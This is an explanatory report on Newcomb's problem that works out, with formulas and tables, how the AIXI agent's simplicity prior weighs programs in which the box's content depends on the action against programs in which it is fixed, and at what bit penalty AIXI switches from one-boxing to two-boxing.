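# How simplicity priors weigh causal-dependence and fixed-content hypotheses in Newcomb's problem

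## Newcomb's problem, the universal prior and the agent AIXI

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain of the outcome. A predictor guesses what the agent will do and, based on that guess, either puts a large sum of money in a box or leaves the box empty. The agent then chooses. Since the problem was first published in 1969, philosophers have disagreed about whether the agent should act as if its choice affected the box's contents.

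An agent that learns needs a hypothesis about why the predictor has succeeded again and again. The content of the box may depend on what the agent does, or it may already be fixed and the run of successes may have another explanation. Some formal theories of learning favour simpler hypotheses from the start, and in Newcomb's problem the size of this initial advantage can decide which boxes the agent takes. The most exact theory of this kind describes an idealised agent named AIXI.

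### The boxes and the two arguments

The physicist William Newcomb thought of the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it. In Nozick's version, a being whose predictions have never failed, as far as the agent knows, prepares two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the second box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, the being puts the $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicts one-boxing, and leaves that box empty if it predicts two-boxing or that the agent will decide by tossing a coin. The agent knows all of this.

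Later writers have tidied the story. As Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out, both boxes in the original are opaque, and Nozick gives no figure for the predictor's accuracy, only the agent's "enormous confidence" in it. The usual version makes the box with $1,000 transparent, which changes nothing in the payoffs:

| | Predictor predicted one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor predicted two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
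|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Proponents of two-boxing compare the payoffs within each column of the table. If the opaque box is full, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in either case, and the agent can no longer change whether the box is full. An option that does better than another in every state of the world dominates it, and a familiar principle of rational choice recommends the dominant option.

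The argument for one-boxing is based on expected value, with each payoff weighted by its probability given the choice. Schmidtz and Wright set the predictor's accuracy at 90 percent. One-boxing then has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000, while two-boxing has 0.1 × $1,001,000 plus 0.9 × $1,000, or $101,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent. That is why Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, regard the problem as less exotic than it looks. Employers guess whether an employee is trustworthy and parents guess what a child intends, usually somewhat better than chance.

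Schmidtz and Wright credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with pointing out that "ninety percent accurate" is ambiguous. Suppose the predictor expects two-boxing from 990 of 1,000 players and is right about 891 of them, and expects one-boxing from the other 10 and is right about 9. Both kinds of prediction are right 90 percent of the time, yet 108 players one-boxed and only 9 of them found the million. The argument for one-boxing depends on the probability of the prediction given the choice, which can't be determined from the success rate alone.

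Schmidtz and Wright trace the conflict between the two arguments to how each divides up the possibilities. The table above has one column for each prediction, and two-boxing dominates. Another table could have columns for "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither dominates. Both tables describe the situation correctly, so the reason for choosing one over the other has to come from outside the tables.

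### Evidential and causal decision theory

Two theories of rational choice supply such a reason. Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an action by the probability of outcomes given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory (CDT) values an action by what it would bring about, and holds fixed the probability of whatever the action cannot affect. Write *a* for the action, *s* for a state that the action does not cause (here, the opaque box being full or empty), and *u* for the payoff. Leaving out a sum over observations that Newcomb's problem does not need, the formulas of Everitt and colleagues become:

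```
EDT:   value of a  =  Σ over s of   P(s | a) · u(s, a)
CDT:   value of a  =  Σ over s of   P(s)     · u(s, a)
```

The evidential and causal calculations differ only in that the first uses P(s | a) and the second uses P(s). An evidential agent treats its own action as evidence about what is in the box, so with a 90 percent predictor it values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, as calculated above. A causal agent uses the same probability *q* of a full box for both actions. One-boxing is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 plus $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *q*, as in the dominance argument.

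The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* compares several formulations of CDT. Some use the probability of a conditional, such as "if the agent were to take one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing". David Lewis's version instead averages over what he called dependency hypotheses, which are complete propositions about what does and does not depend causally on the agent's acts. The versions give the same answer to the standard Newcomb problem.

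Nozick gave an example that makes the causal rule attractive. Joe's father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who did not have it. The disease is genetically linked to an academic bent. Joe would like to be an academic, but notices that if he goes into athletics, he is less likely to be Stu's son. In Schmidtz and Wright's retelling, Nozick thought it would be wild to pick a career for that reason, because nothing Joe does now can change who his father is. A causal decision theorist views the million dollars in the same way, because the choice cannot change whether the money is already there.

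Defenders of one-boxing reply that one-boxers end up richer, and causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4 percent of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3 percent favoured one-boxing.

Both formulas take their probabilities as given. So does an older framework due to Leonard Savage, which uses a probability distribution for each action over what the agent will observe if it takes that action. Everitt and colleagues note that one can fill in this distribution causally or evidentially, and that Savage's theory does not specify which. AIXI also uses a distribution over observations for each action, but it computes that distribution from a set of programs, and the result depends on each program's weight.

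### Weight by program length

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine if its input starts with the right program. A program here is a string of zeros and ones, and its length is the number of bits it contains.

Ray Solomonoff used such a machine in 1964 to turn the preference for simple explanations into numbers. Feed the machine the results of fair coin flips, and ask how probable it is that the output begins with the observations *x*. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the answer as a sum:

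```
M(x)  =  Σ 2^(−length of p),   over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x
```

The power of two is the probability that the flips produce a given program. A particular three-bit program comes up with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8, and a particular program of *n* bits with probability 2^(−n). "Minimal" means that the sum does not count a program again with idle bits added to the end. This assignment of weights is the universal prior.

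Take a program of 200 bits and another of 210 bits, both of which produce everything the agent has observed. The ratio of their weights is 2^(−210) to 2^(−200), which is 2^(−10), so the longer program starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of the shorter. The same holds for programs of 5,000 and 5,010 bits. Only the difference counts, and it counts exponentially: a program 20 bits longer than its rival starts with less than a millionth of the rival's weight. (Lengths also depend on which universal machine one picks.)

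The universal prior gives some weight to every program consistent with the evidence, which fits Epicurus's advice to keep every consistent explanation. Short programs contribute most of the sum, which fits William of Ockham's preference for the simplest explanation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million ones in a row have low complexity because a few words describe them, while a million random digits have high complexity because there is hardly any shorter way to describe them than to write them out.

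A convergence theorem gives a reason to take these weights seriously. If a computable process generates a series of yes-or-no observations, predictions from the universal prior converge on that process's true probabilities. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a version of Solomonoff's result in which the expected squared error, summed over all time, is at most about 0.35 times the complexity of the true process in bits, plus a constant. This bound is higher for more complex processes but always finite. The theorem concerns the agent's future observations. Hutter warns that no equally strong guarantee holds for the rewards of an agent whose actions affect what it observes.

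### Evidence in bits

Since the prior comes in bits, it helps to put evidence in bits too. Bayes' rule relates the odds between two hypotheses before an observation to the odds after it: multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Logarithms to base 2 turn the multiplication into addition:

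```
log posterior odds  =  log prior odds  +  log likelihood ratio
```

Evidence can overcome a hypothesis's disadvantage in length only if the competing hypotheses give that evidence different probabilities. Suppose hypothesis A needs 10 more bits of program than hypothesis B, so the log prior odds for A are −10. If A correctly predicts each outcome in a series with certainty, while B gives each outcome a probability of one half, each outcome adds one bit to A's log odds. The two hypotheses are level after ten outcomes, and A leads by 32 to 1 after fifteen. If A and B instead give every outcome the same probability, each observation adds log 1, which is zero, and A is still 10 bits behind after a million observations.

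AIXI's programs are deterministic, so any program that fails to reproduce the record so far is eliminated. Hutter represents a noisy environment as a mixture of deterministic ones. The hypothesis "each outcome is a coin flip" therefore enters as many programs, each containing one particular series of outcomes, which adds one bit per outcome to its length. Each new outcome eliminates half of the remaining programs. A program that survives ten outcomes has used ten bits to specify them, and A gains exactly ten bits on B in the sum above, because evidence for a hypothesis is the same quantity as the bits saved in describing the data.

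### AIXI's choice rule

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, proposed AIXI in 2000 as a theory of an ideal agent in an unknown environment. Agent and environment take turns. In cycle *k* the agent takes an action a(k), and the environment returns a percept, which has two parts: an observation o(k) and a reward r(k), a number. This goes on until a final cycle *m*. AIXI picks its action by the following rule, where *U* is the universal machine and *q* ranges over programs for the environment:

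```
a(k)  =  arg max  Σ    ...  max   Σ     [ r(k) + ... + r(m) ]  ·  Σ 2^(−length of q)
          a(k)  o(k)r(k)    a(m) o(m)r(m)                         q

where q ranges over programs with  U(q, a(1)...a(m)) = o(1)r(1)...o(m)r(m)
```

The rule is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum includes every program that outputs the whole sequence of percepts when given the whole sequence of actions as input. The actions and percepts from past cycles are the real ones, so this condition excludes every program whose output doesn't match the agent's history. Each remaining program keeps its weight of 2^(−length). Actions in future cycles are hypothetical, so the rule feeds each possible action into each remaining program and records the resulting percepts.

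The expression in square brackets adds up the rewards from now to the end. The sums over percepts average these totals, using the weights of the programs that produce those percepts. The "max" in front of each later action means that the agent assumes it will also choose well in the future. The "arg max" selects the present action with the highest average.

With only one choice left, the formula shrinks to a score for each action:

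```
score(a)  =  Σ 2^(−length of q) · (reward that q returns for a),   over all q consistent with the history
```

Suppose that only two programs are consistent with what AIXI has observed. The shorter one returns a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The other is three bits longer, so it has an eighth of the weight, and it returns 0 for left and 20 for right. If the shorter program's weight is set to 1, left scores 1 and right scores 20/8, or 2.5. AIXI goes right, although it assigns the shorter program eight times the probability, because its choice depends on the size of the rewards as well as the weights.

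AIXI is ideal in the sense that, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states, no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Other agents can still collect more reward in some environments. Because AIXI's optimality depends on the prior, someone who thinks the prior weighs the hypotheses in Newcomb's problem badly has no reason to defer to AIXI's choice there.

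No one can run AIXI to see what it does. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that an ordinary program cannot, in general, even approach AIXI's actions by better and better guesses, partly because no such program can always detect when two actions are exactly tied. Hutter had thought in 2009 that this kind of approximation was possible. An agent that settles for an action within a small margin of the best can avoid the difficulty. Claims about AIXI in Newcomb's problem therefore rest on reasoning about which programs fit the agent's observations and how long those programs are.

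### What a chronological program can depend on

One restriction on the programs remains. An environment that responded on Monday to what the agent does on Friday would make nonsense of taking turns. Hutter's 2003 paper rules this out by picturing agent and environment as two Turing machines joined by a pair of tapes. In each cycle the agent writes its action, the environment reads it and writes a percept, and the agent reads the percept. He calls machines that keep to this order chronological. Leike and Hutter state the condition as an equation: if two sequences of actions agree up to step *t*, the environment must give the same probabilities to the percepts up to step *t*, however the sequences differ afterwards. (The weighted mixture of all such environments goes by the name of universal chronological semimeasure in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*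 (2025). A semimeasure is like a probability distribution except that its total may fall short of one.)

A percept can therefore depend on earlier actions but not later ones. It can also depend on the action of its own cycle, because the environment reads that action before it writes the percept.

Newcomb's problem fits this pattern, even though the predictor fills the box before the agent chooses. In the early cycles the agent learns the rules and perhaps the predictor's record. In the decisive cycle it outputs "one box" or "both", and the next percept shows how much money it found. No earlier percept showed the box's content, so the agent first receives that information after it acts. A program that returns $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing is therefore chronological. The definition orders the actions and percepts that pass between agent and environment, but not the events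 inside the world that a program simulates. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) make a similar point about prediction in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, noting that an agent's "future observations" include past events that it has not yet found out about.

When the box is opaque, the programs consistent with what AIXI has observed before it chooses include some in which the box is full whatever the agent does, some in which it is empty whatever the agent does, and some that compute the content from the action. If the box were glass, the agent would see whether it held money in the percept before its choice, and no chronological program could make that percept depend on the choice.

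## Three hypotheses about the box and the weight at which the choice changes

When AIXI is about to choose its boxes, a vast number of programs still match everything it has observed. These programs may differ about the weather or the colour of the predictor's coat, but the choice depends only on how much money each program returns for each action. Participants in an online debate about AIXI sorted the programs into three classes by these amounts.

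| Content of the opaque box | Reward for one-boxing | Reward for two-boxing | One-boxing minus two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, whatever the action | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| Empty, whatever the action | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Full after one-boxing, empty after two-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | +$999,000 |

The first two rows are the fixed-content hypotheses, and the third is the causal-dependence hypothesis. The dominance argument for two-boxing uses only the first two rows, where taking both boxes always adds $1,000. It does not apply to the third row, where the content changes with the action. An agent that gives the third row any weight must compare a likely gain of $1,000 with a possible loss of $999,000.

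Two actions and two possible contents also allow a fourth class of hypotheses, in which the box is empty after one-boxing and full after two-boxing, so the predictor is always wrong. The debate left this class out. It has little weight after a long run of correct predictions, but it matters when the predictor sometimes makes mistakes.

### Reward tables without dates

The third row of the table does not specify when the box was filled. Suppose a program simulates a predictor who fills the box on Monday and an agent who chooses on Tuesday. The program can read AIXI's action before computing Monday's events, and then simulate a Monday on which the predictor guessed that action. Another program simulates an assistant who secretly empties the box on Tuesday if the agent reaches for both boxes. The two programs return the same rewards. If they are also equally long and match the same past observations,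 they have the same weight, and replacing one with the other would not change AIXI's choice.

A reader of the Monday program's code might say that Tuesday's action affects the past, depending on which parts of the computation the reader takes to represent Monday. The universal prior weights a program only by the length of its code, so it adds no penalty for a simulated effect that comes before its cause. An odd order of events can lower a program's weight only if it takes extra bits to write, which depends on the program's design.

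One participant in the debate complained that the third class describes a predictor who cheats or works magic, and so isn't predicting at all. That may be true of some programs in the class, but AIXI should give them less weight only if the cheating or magic makes them longer.

### What could make the content match the choice

Under the causal-dependence hypothesis, the content of the opaque box depends causally on the agent's action, just as the can that drops out of a vending machine depends on the button the customer presses. The hypothesis does not specify the mechanism.

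The predictor might use a trick after the player chooses. In an example from the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, the predictor always puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box and removes it through a hidden trapdoor if the player also takes the transparent box. The choice then affects the contents through ordinary causation from earlier to later, and one-boxing is the reasonable response. Careful statements of the problem exclude this. In lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, the player watches the box closely enough to be sure that no money enters or leaves it after the choice. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) requires that nobody can change the contents once the predictor has filled the boxes.

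In backward causation, the effect comes earlier than its cause. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, take an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man notices that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. He keeps up the habit for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying it. Price and Liu turn the story into a Newcomb problem by charging the man tuppence for each "Click!". The envelope already contains a bill or it doesn't, so silence saves him tuppence either way, but he never finds a bill when he pays to say "Click!".

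The trapdoor changes the content of the box, while backward causation would determine what the content had been all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) treats this difference between changing the past and influencing it as essential to any coherent account of the concept. A camera inside the box would film the million disappearing through the trapdoor, but under backward causation it would record the same content from Monday until the player opened the box. Neal excludes backward causation too, by making the predictor part of the physical world and unable to see the future, and he notes that Nozick had already set it aside.

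In 1956 the philosopher Max Black published an objection to backward causation that philosophers call the bilking argument. He argued that someone could observe the supposed effect and then prevent its cause. For example, a player who saw that the box was full could take both boxes. AIXI cannot do this when the box is opaque. When the box is glass, the chronological condition already excludes causal dependence, so the causal-dependence hypothesis applies only where the agent cannot carry out Black's test.

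Writers disagree about which cases count as backward causation. Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, sets the game in a classical, deterministic universe, and Neal objects that the story contains no backward causation in the ordinary sense. Dummett called much the same kind of case "quasi-causation" in 1954 and "backwards causality" ten years later. Price and Liu argue that this choice of words creates a difficulty for causal decision theory. If causes must by definition come before their effects, causal theorists must explain why a rule of rational choice should respect that definition in a case like Dummett's. If a cause is whatever it is rational to use as a means to an end, they must settle what is rational before they can decide what causes what. Price prefers to define causes as means to ends. He told the New Statesman (2025) that one-boxing counts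 as a cause because it gets him what he wants, which is for the predictor to fill the box. The dispute doesn't affect AIXI's choice, which depends only on the rewards and the weights.

The box's contents could causally depend on the player's choice without tricks or backward causation. Neal argues that a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating the player's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, the player cannot tell while deciding whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, her decision comes before the predictor fills the box and helps determine what goes into it. Neal concludes that even causal decision theory recommends one-boxing in this case, although he recommends two-boxing against any predictor possible with present technology.

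A common cause could also explain the match. Suppose the agent is a computer program, and the predictor ran a copy of it yesterday and saw it output "one box". The program gives the same output today. Today's output doesn't affect the box, but it comes from the same code as the prediction. This is closer to what most writers mean by Newcomb's problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls problems "Newcomblike" when an action gives evidence about the world beyond what it causes.

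The common-cause hypothesis has no separate row in the table because AIXI evaluates each program by feeding in each possible action. Suppose that in one program yesterday's test came out "one box" and the predictor filled the box. When AIXI feeds in "both", the box is still full and the program returns $1,001,000. The test explains the prediction but does not affect the action, which comes from outside the program, so AIXI scores this program as a fixed-content hypothesis. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) states the general restriction that, given the past and the present action, the environment's output cannot depend on AIXI's policy, its rule for choosing. A programmer could restore the link between the test and the action by having the program infer yesterday's test result from the action and fill the box accordingly. The program would then return the rewards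 in the third row, and AIXI would score it as it does the trapdoor.

All these mechanisms produce a correlation between the box's contents and the players' choices, but luck can produce one too. A predictor who tosses a coin before each game has a one in 64 chance of being right about six players in a row, and the record of those six games would then show a perfect match. A real correlation across many players can also disappear for one of them. Suppose the predictor fills the box for everyone under thirty, because younger players one-box more often. A twenty-five-year-old who knows this can be sure the box is full whatever she decides. Neal rules out such cases by requiring that nothing the player knows changes the probability that the prediction is correct, given her choice.

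### The decision threshold

AIXI has to weigh the three classes of programs together. The causal-dependence programs have a share *w* of the total weight, the programs with a full box have a share *f*, and the programs with an empty box have a share *e*, so *w* + *f* + *e* = 1. The calculation below assumes that AIXI has no later choices to consider and that its reward equals the money it finds. The calculation is original to this report and uses AIXI's scoring rule and these payoffs.

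```
one-boxing   =  1,000,000·w  +  1,000,000·f  +      0·e
two-boxing   =      1,000·w  +  1,001,000·f  +  1,000·e

difference   =    999,000·w  −  1,000·(f + e)
             =    999,000·w  −  1,000·(1 − w)
             =  1,000,000·w  −  1,000
```

One-boxing gives up $1,000 for a probability *w* of gaining $1,000,000, so it has the higher expected value when *w* is greater than 0.001. The two actions have equal expected value when *w* is exactly 0.001, and two-boxing is better when *w* is lower.

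The choice depends on the shares *f* and *e* only through their sum. In the debate, one participant expected AIXI to work out that the predictor had foreseen two-boxing, and so to become almost certain that the box was empty. This would lower the expected value of both actions by the same amount. Suppose the empty-box programs have 99.8 percent of the weight and the causal-dependence programs have 0.2 percent. One-boxing then has an expected value of $2,000. Two-boxing pays $1,000 in either case, so AIXI one-boxes, although it is almost sure that it will find the box empty.

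Neal asks players to be so sure of the rules that they ignore the possibility of error. An agent that weighs these three hypotheses by expected reward must be more than 99.9 percent sure that the content is fixed before two-boxing has the higher value. AIXI cannot be certain of the rules, because the universal prior gives some weight to every program that matches its observations. A causal decision theorist can raise a similar question about credence using David Lewis's dependency hypotheses, which are about causes instead of programs.

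### From weight to bits

The complexity penalty is the number of extra bits that the causal-dependence hypothesis needs compared with the fixed-content hypotheses taken together. If the penalty is *k* bits and the evidence so far favours neither side, the causal-dependence programs have 2^(−k) times the combined weight of the fixed-content programs. Their share of the total is then:

```
w  =  1 / (1 + 2^k)
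```

Putting this share into the formula for the difference gives the following results.

| Complexity penalty | Weight of fixed content to dependence | Share *w* | One-boxing minus two-boxing | AIXI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 32 to 1 | 0.0303 | about +$29,303 | One-boxing |
| 9 bits | 512 to 1 | 0.00195 | about +$949 | One-boxing |
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 | 0.000976 | about −$24 | Two-boxing |
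| 20 bits | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.00000095 | about −$999 | Two-boxing |

The choice changes when the penalty reaches about 9.96 bits, so raising the penalty from 9 to 10 bits is enough to reverse it. However large the penalty becomes, the difference never falls below −$1,000, because one-boxing can cost at most the money in the transparent box.

The words "taken together" in the definition matter near the threshold. Suppose the shortest full-box program and the shortest empty-box program are each 200 bits long, the shortest causal-dependence program is 209 bits long, and no other program has appreciable weight. The penalty is then 10 bits: 9 for the difference in length, and 1 because the two fixed-content programs together have twice the weight of either one. AIXI therefore two-boxes, whereas it would one-box if the penalty were 9 bits. In practice each class contains many programs of different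 lengths, so the penalty depends on total weights and need not be a whole number.

### Other prizes and fallible predictors

The threshold of 0.001 comes from the ratio of the prizes. With a small prize *s* in the transparent box and a possible large prize *L* in the opaque one, the same steps give a difference of *w* × *L* − *s*, so one-boxing is better when *w* exceeds *s*/*L*. This requires a penalty of less than log₂(*L*/*s* − 1) bits.

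| Small prize | Large prize | Threshold for *w* | Penalty at which the choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 19.93 bits |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 9.96 bits |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 0.1 | 3.17 bits |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| $999,999 | $1,000,000 | 0.999999 | −19.93 bits |

The $10,000 prize comes from Mackie's *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977). Mackie reduced the amount from $1,000,000 because he found it hard to say whether a million dollars would be a blessing or a curse. The change doesn't affect the dominance argument, but it can reverse the choice of an agent that uses the universal prior. With a penalty of 5 bits, AIXI prefers one-boxing by $29,303 in the standard problem and two-boxing by about $697 in Mackie's version.

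With $999,999 in the transparent box, one-boxing gains $1 if the content depends on the action and loses $999,999 if it doesn't. The negative number in the last row of the table means the causal-dependence programs must outweigh the fixed-content programs by almost 20 bits before AIXI will one-box. If the two sides have equal weight, two-boxing is better by $499,999. An agent could therefore believe that its choice very probably determines the content and still be right, by its own estimates, to take both boxes.

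These results assume that every dollar is worth the same to the agent. Neal makes a similar assumption for his players and points out that the sums of money can be adjusted if it fails. If it fails and the sums are not adjusted, *f* and *e* no longer cancel. An agent who values an extra $1,000 less after receiving a million gains less from two-boxing when the box is full than when it is empty, so its opinion about which is more likely affects its choice again.

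A predictor who sometimes makes mistakes brings back the fourth class of programs, in which the content is always the opposite of what a correct prediction would produce. AIXI represents such a predictor as a mixture of programs in which the prediction is right and programs in which it is wrong. If *v* is the share of the wrong-prediction programs, with *w* as before for those in which the prediction follows the action correctly, the difference becomes:

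```
one-boxing minus two-boxing  =  1,000,000·(w − v)  −  1,000
```

Suppose AIXI gives no weight to fixed content and takes the predictor to be right with probability *R*. Then *w* is *R*, *v* is 1 − *R*, and one-boxing is better when *R* exceeds 0.5005. An evidential decision theorist requires the same accuracy of the predictor. If AIXI also gives weight to fixed content, a 90 percent predictor raises the combined weight that the two kinds of dependence need for one-boxing to be better from 0.001 to 0.00125. With a penalty of 9 bits, one-boxing is still better by about $559.

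The wrong-prediction programs matter more when AIXI has seen few predictions or none. Turning a predictor who is always right into one who is always wrong may take only a small change to the code. If that change adds one bit to the program, *v* starts at half of *w*, which halves the expected gain from dependence.

### How far the fixed-content programs have to lead

One participant in the online debate argued, roughly, that AIXI would two-box because programs that fix the box as full or empty are simpler than programs that compute its content from the action, and so receive more weight. On this argument, AIXI earns $1,000 more by two-boxing in each fixed-content program, so it two-boxes as long as the fixed-content classes "win out" over the causal-dependence class. The participant also held the converse, that AIXI could justify one-boxing only if the causal-dependence programs won out.

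Both claims fail if "winning out" means having more weight. In the row for a 5-bit penalty, fixed content is 32 times as probable as dependence, but AIXI still one-boxes, with an expected gain of more than $29,000. With the standard prizes, AIXI two-boxes only if the fixed-content programs outweigh the causal-dependence programs by more than 999 to 1. The choice therefore depends on how much simpler the fixed-content programs are.

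The correction does not establish that AIXI one-boxes either. The participant who defended the causal-dependence programs guessed that the dependence would take less than a hundred bits to write, and treated this as a modest penalty, but ten bits would already be enough to make AIXI two-box. At a penalty of 100 bits, *w* is below 10^(−30) and two-boxing is better by $1,000 to the nearest cent. AIXI would then need just over 90 bits of evidence for dependence before it one-boxed.

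## Whether the action is an input to the program or part of its output

AIXI feeds each possible action into its programs and compares the rewards they output. A different agent could apply the universal prior to programs that take no input and print a complete history, including the agent's own actions. The agent would then judge an action by the histories that contain it.

The two designs can be called the input format and the output format. An input-format program answers a question such as "how much money appears if the action is 'both'?" An output-format program makes a claim such as "the agent takes both boxes and finds $1,000". Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* sets the two priors side by side. With *a* for the actions and *e* for the percepts, they are roughly:

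```
input format:    weight of e given a     =  Σ 2^(−length of p),   over p with  U(p, a) = e
output format:   weight of a and e       =  Σ 2^(−length of p),   over p whose output begins a(1)e(1)a(2)e(2)...
```

In the output format, the weights of the four combinations of action and content in Newcomb's problem add up to at most 1. The input format assigns no probability to the action itself. For each action, the weights of a full and an empty box add up to at most 1, so the four combinations can total as much as 2.

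### The dispute over Hutter's equations

Participants in the online debate disagreed about which format Hutter had used. One held that AIXI's programs take no input and print triples of action, percept and reward. This participant sorted the programs by the triple each one prints for the decisive cycle.

| Class | Action | Percept | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One-boxing | Opaque box full | $1,000,000 |
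| 2 | Two-boxing | Opaque box empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | One-boxing | Opaque box empty | $0 |
| 4 | Two-boxing | Opaque box full | $1,001,000 |
| 5 | Either | Anything else, such as a pink elephant | Any |

An agent that knows some physics gives class 5 almost no weight. Writing p1 to p4 for the weights of the other classes, the participant calculated the average reward among the programs that print each action:

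```
one-boxing   =  (1,000,000·p1  +          0·p3) / (p1 + p3)
two-boxing   =  (    1,000·p2  +  1,001,000·p4) / (p2 + p4)
```

Classes 1 and 2 are consistent with a reliable predictor, while classes 3 and 4 are not. The participant concluded that an agent with enough evidence that it faces Newcomb's problem will one-box, because it must give class 1 far more weight than class 3, and class 2 far more than class 4.

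Much weaker evidence would be enough to favor one-boxing. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that one-boxing is better whenever the probability of a full box is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) derives the general condition that this difference must exceed the small prize divided by the large one. For AIXI, the same threshold applied to the weight of the causal-dependence hypothesis, but here the content need not depend on the action in any program. If the content and the action are statistically independent, the difference is zero and two-boxing is better by $1,000, so making the action part of the output does not by itself lead to one-boxing.

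An opponent replied that Hutter's environment programs do read the agent's actions. The first participant traced AIXI's choice rule back to a formula for the universal prior that contains no actions. The opponent then pointed to a later formula and a footnote. The first participant conceded the point but thought it made no difference to the argument.

Hutter's text supports the opponent. The formula without actions comes from his chapter on predicting sequences, where there is no agent. In the chapter on AIXI, he says he will "generalize ξ to include actions as conditions", where ξ is his symbol for the universal prior. The new formula is the input-format sum above, and the footnote defines a program's result as what the universal machine returns when given both the program and the actions. The two priors are easy to confuse because Hutter uses ξ for both.

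The concession matters more than the participant thought. AIXI does not include programs p1 to p4, because none of its programs specifies the agent's action. It may still one-box, but only if it gives enough weight to programs whose outputs differ between the two actions.

The same participant proposed a way to write such a program without letting the action affect the box. The program assumes that the agent will one-box, fills the box, and runs forever without output if the action is "both". In Hutter's sum, a program that returns nothing for an action adds nothing to that action's score. A counterpart program leaves the box empty and returns a percept only for two-boxing. If the two programs each get half the weight, one-boxing scores $500,000 and two-boxing scores $500.

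This only partly reproduces the output format, because AIXI does not rescale the weights of the remaining programs. If the empty-box program has 2,000 times the weight of the full-box program, one-boxing scores about $500 and two-boxing about $1,000, so AIXI two-boxes. An output-format agent with the same weights averages only over the histories that contain each action, so it compares $1,000,000 for one-boxing with $1,000 for two-boxing, and one-boxes.

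### One earlier fact behind the action and the prediction

Everitt and colleagues write down what a common-cause hypothesis has to contain. Let *s* be a hidden state, meaning facts that the agent cannot observe before it chooses. In Newcomb's problem they use the content of the box as the hidden state. The probability of the state, the action and the percept together is then a product of three factors:

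```
P(s, a, e)  =  P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)
```

The first factor is the probability of each state of the box, full or empty. The second is the probability of each action given that state, so it can express that an agent facing a full box will probably one-box. The third gives the percept that results from the state and the action.

An input-format program can supply the first and third factors but not P(a | s), because the action comes from outside the program. Hutter's picture of two Turing machines has the same limitation, because the agent and environment have separate work tapes, neither can access the other's, and only the agent's actions pass from one to the other. Even a program that simulates a copy of the agent cannot encode the fact that the copied code also produces the action.

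Wyeth and Hutter describe how to convert an output-format hypothesis into an input-format one by computing the probability of each percept given the history and the latest action, then using those probabilities as an environment. Converting the common-cause hypothesis this way gives an environment in which the box is probably full after one-boxing and probably empty after two-boxing, which is the causal-dependence hypothesis. The input format can therefore reproduce the rewards that a common cause predicts, but only as effects of the action. Converting an input-format hypothesis into an output-format one requires adding probabilities for the actions, which can be chosen arbitrarily.

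### The same predictor in both formats

Everitt and colleagues work through a predictor with an error rate of 1 percent and even prior odds on the content. The agent one-boxes with probability 0.99 if the box is full and 0.01 if it is empty, which gives four joint probabilities:

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Opaque box empty | 0.005 | 0.495 |

When the action is part of the program's output, these figures mean that a history in which the action and the content match has 99 times the weight of one in which they don't, an advantage of about 6.6 bits.

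An agent that conditions on one-boxing uses only the first column. There, the full box has a probability of 0.495 out of a total of 0.5, or 99 percent, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000. In the second column, the full box has a probability of 1 percent, so two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

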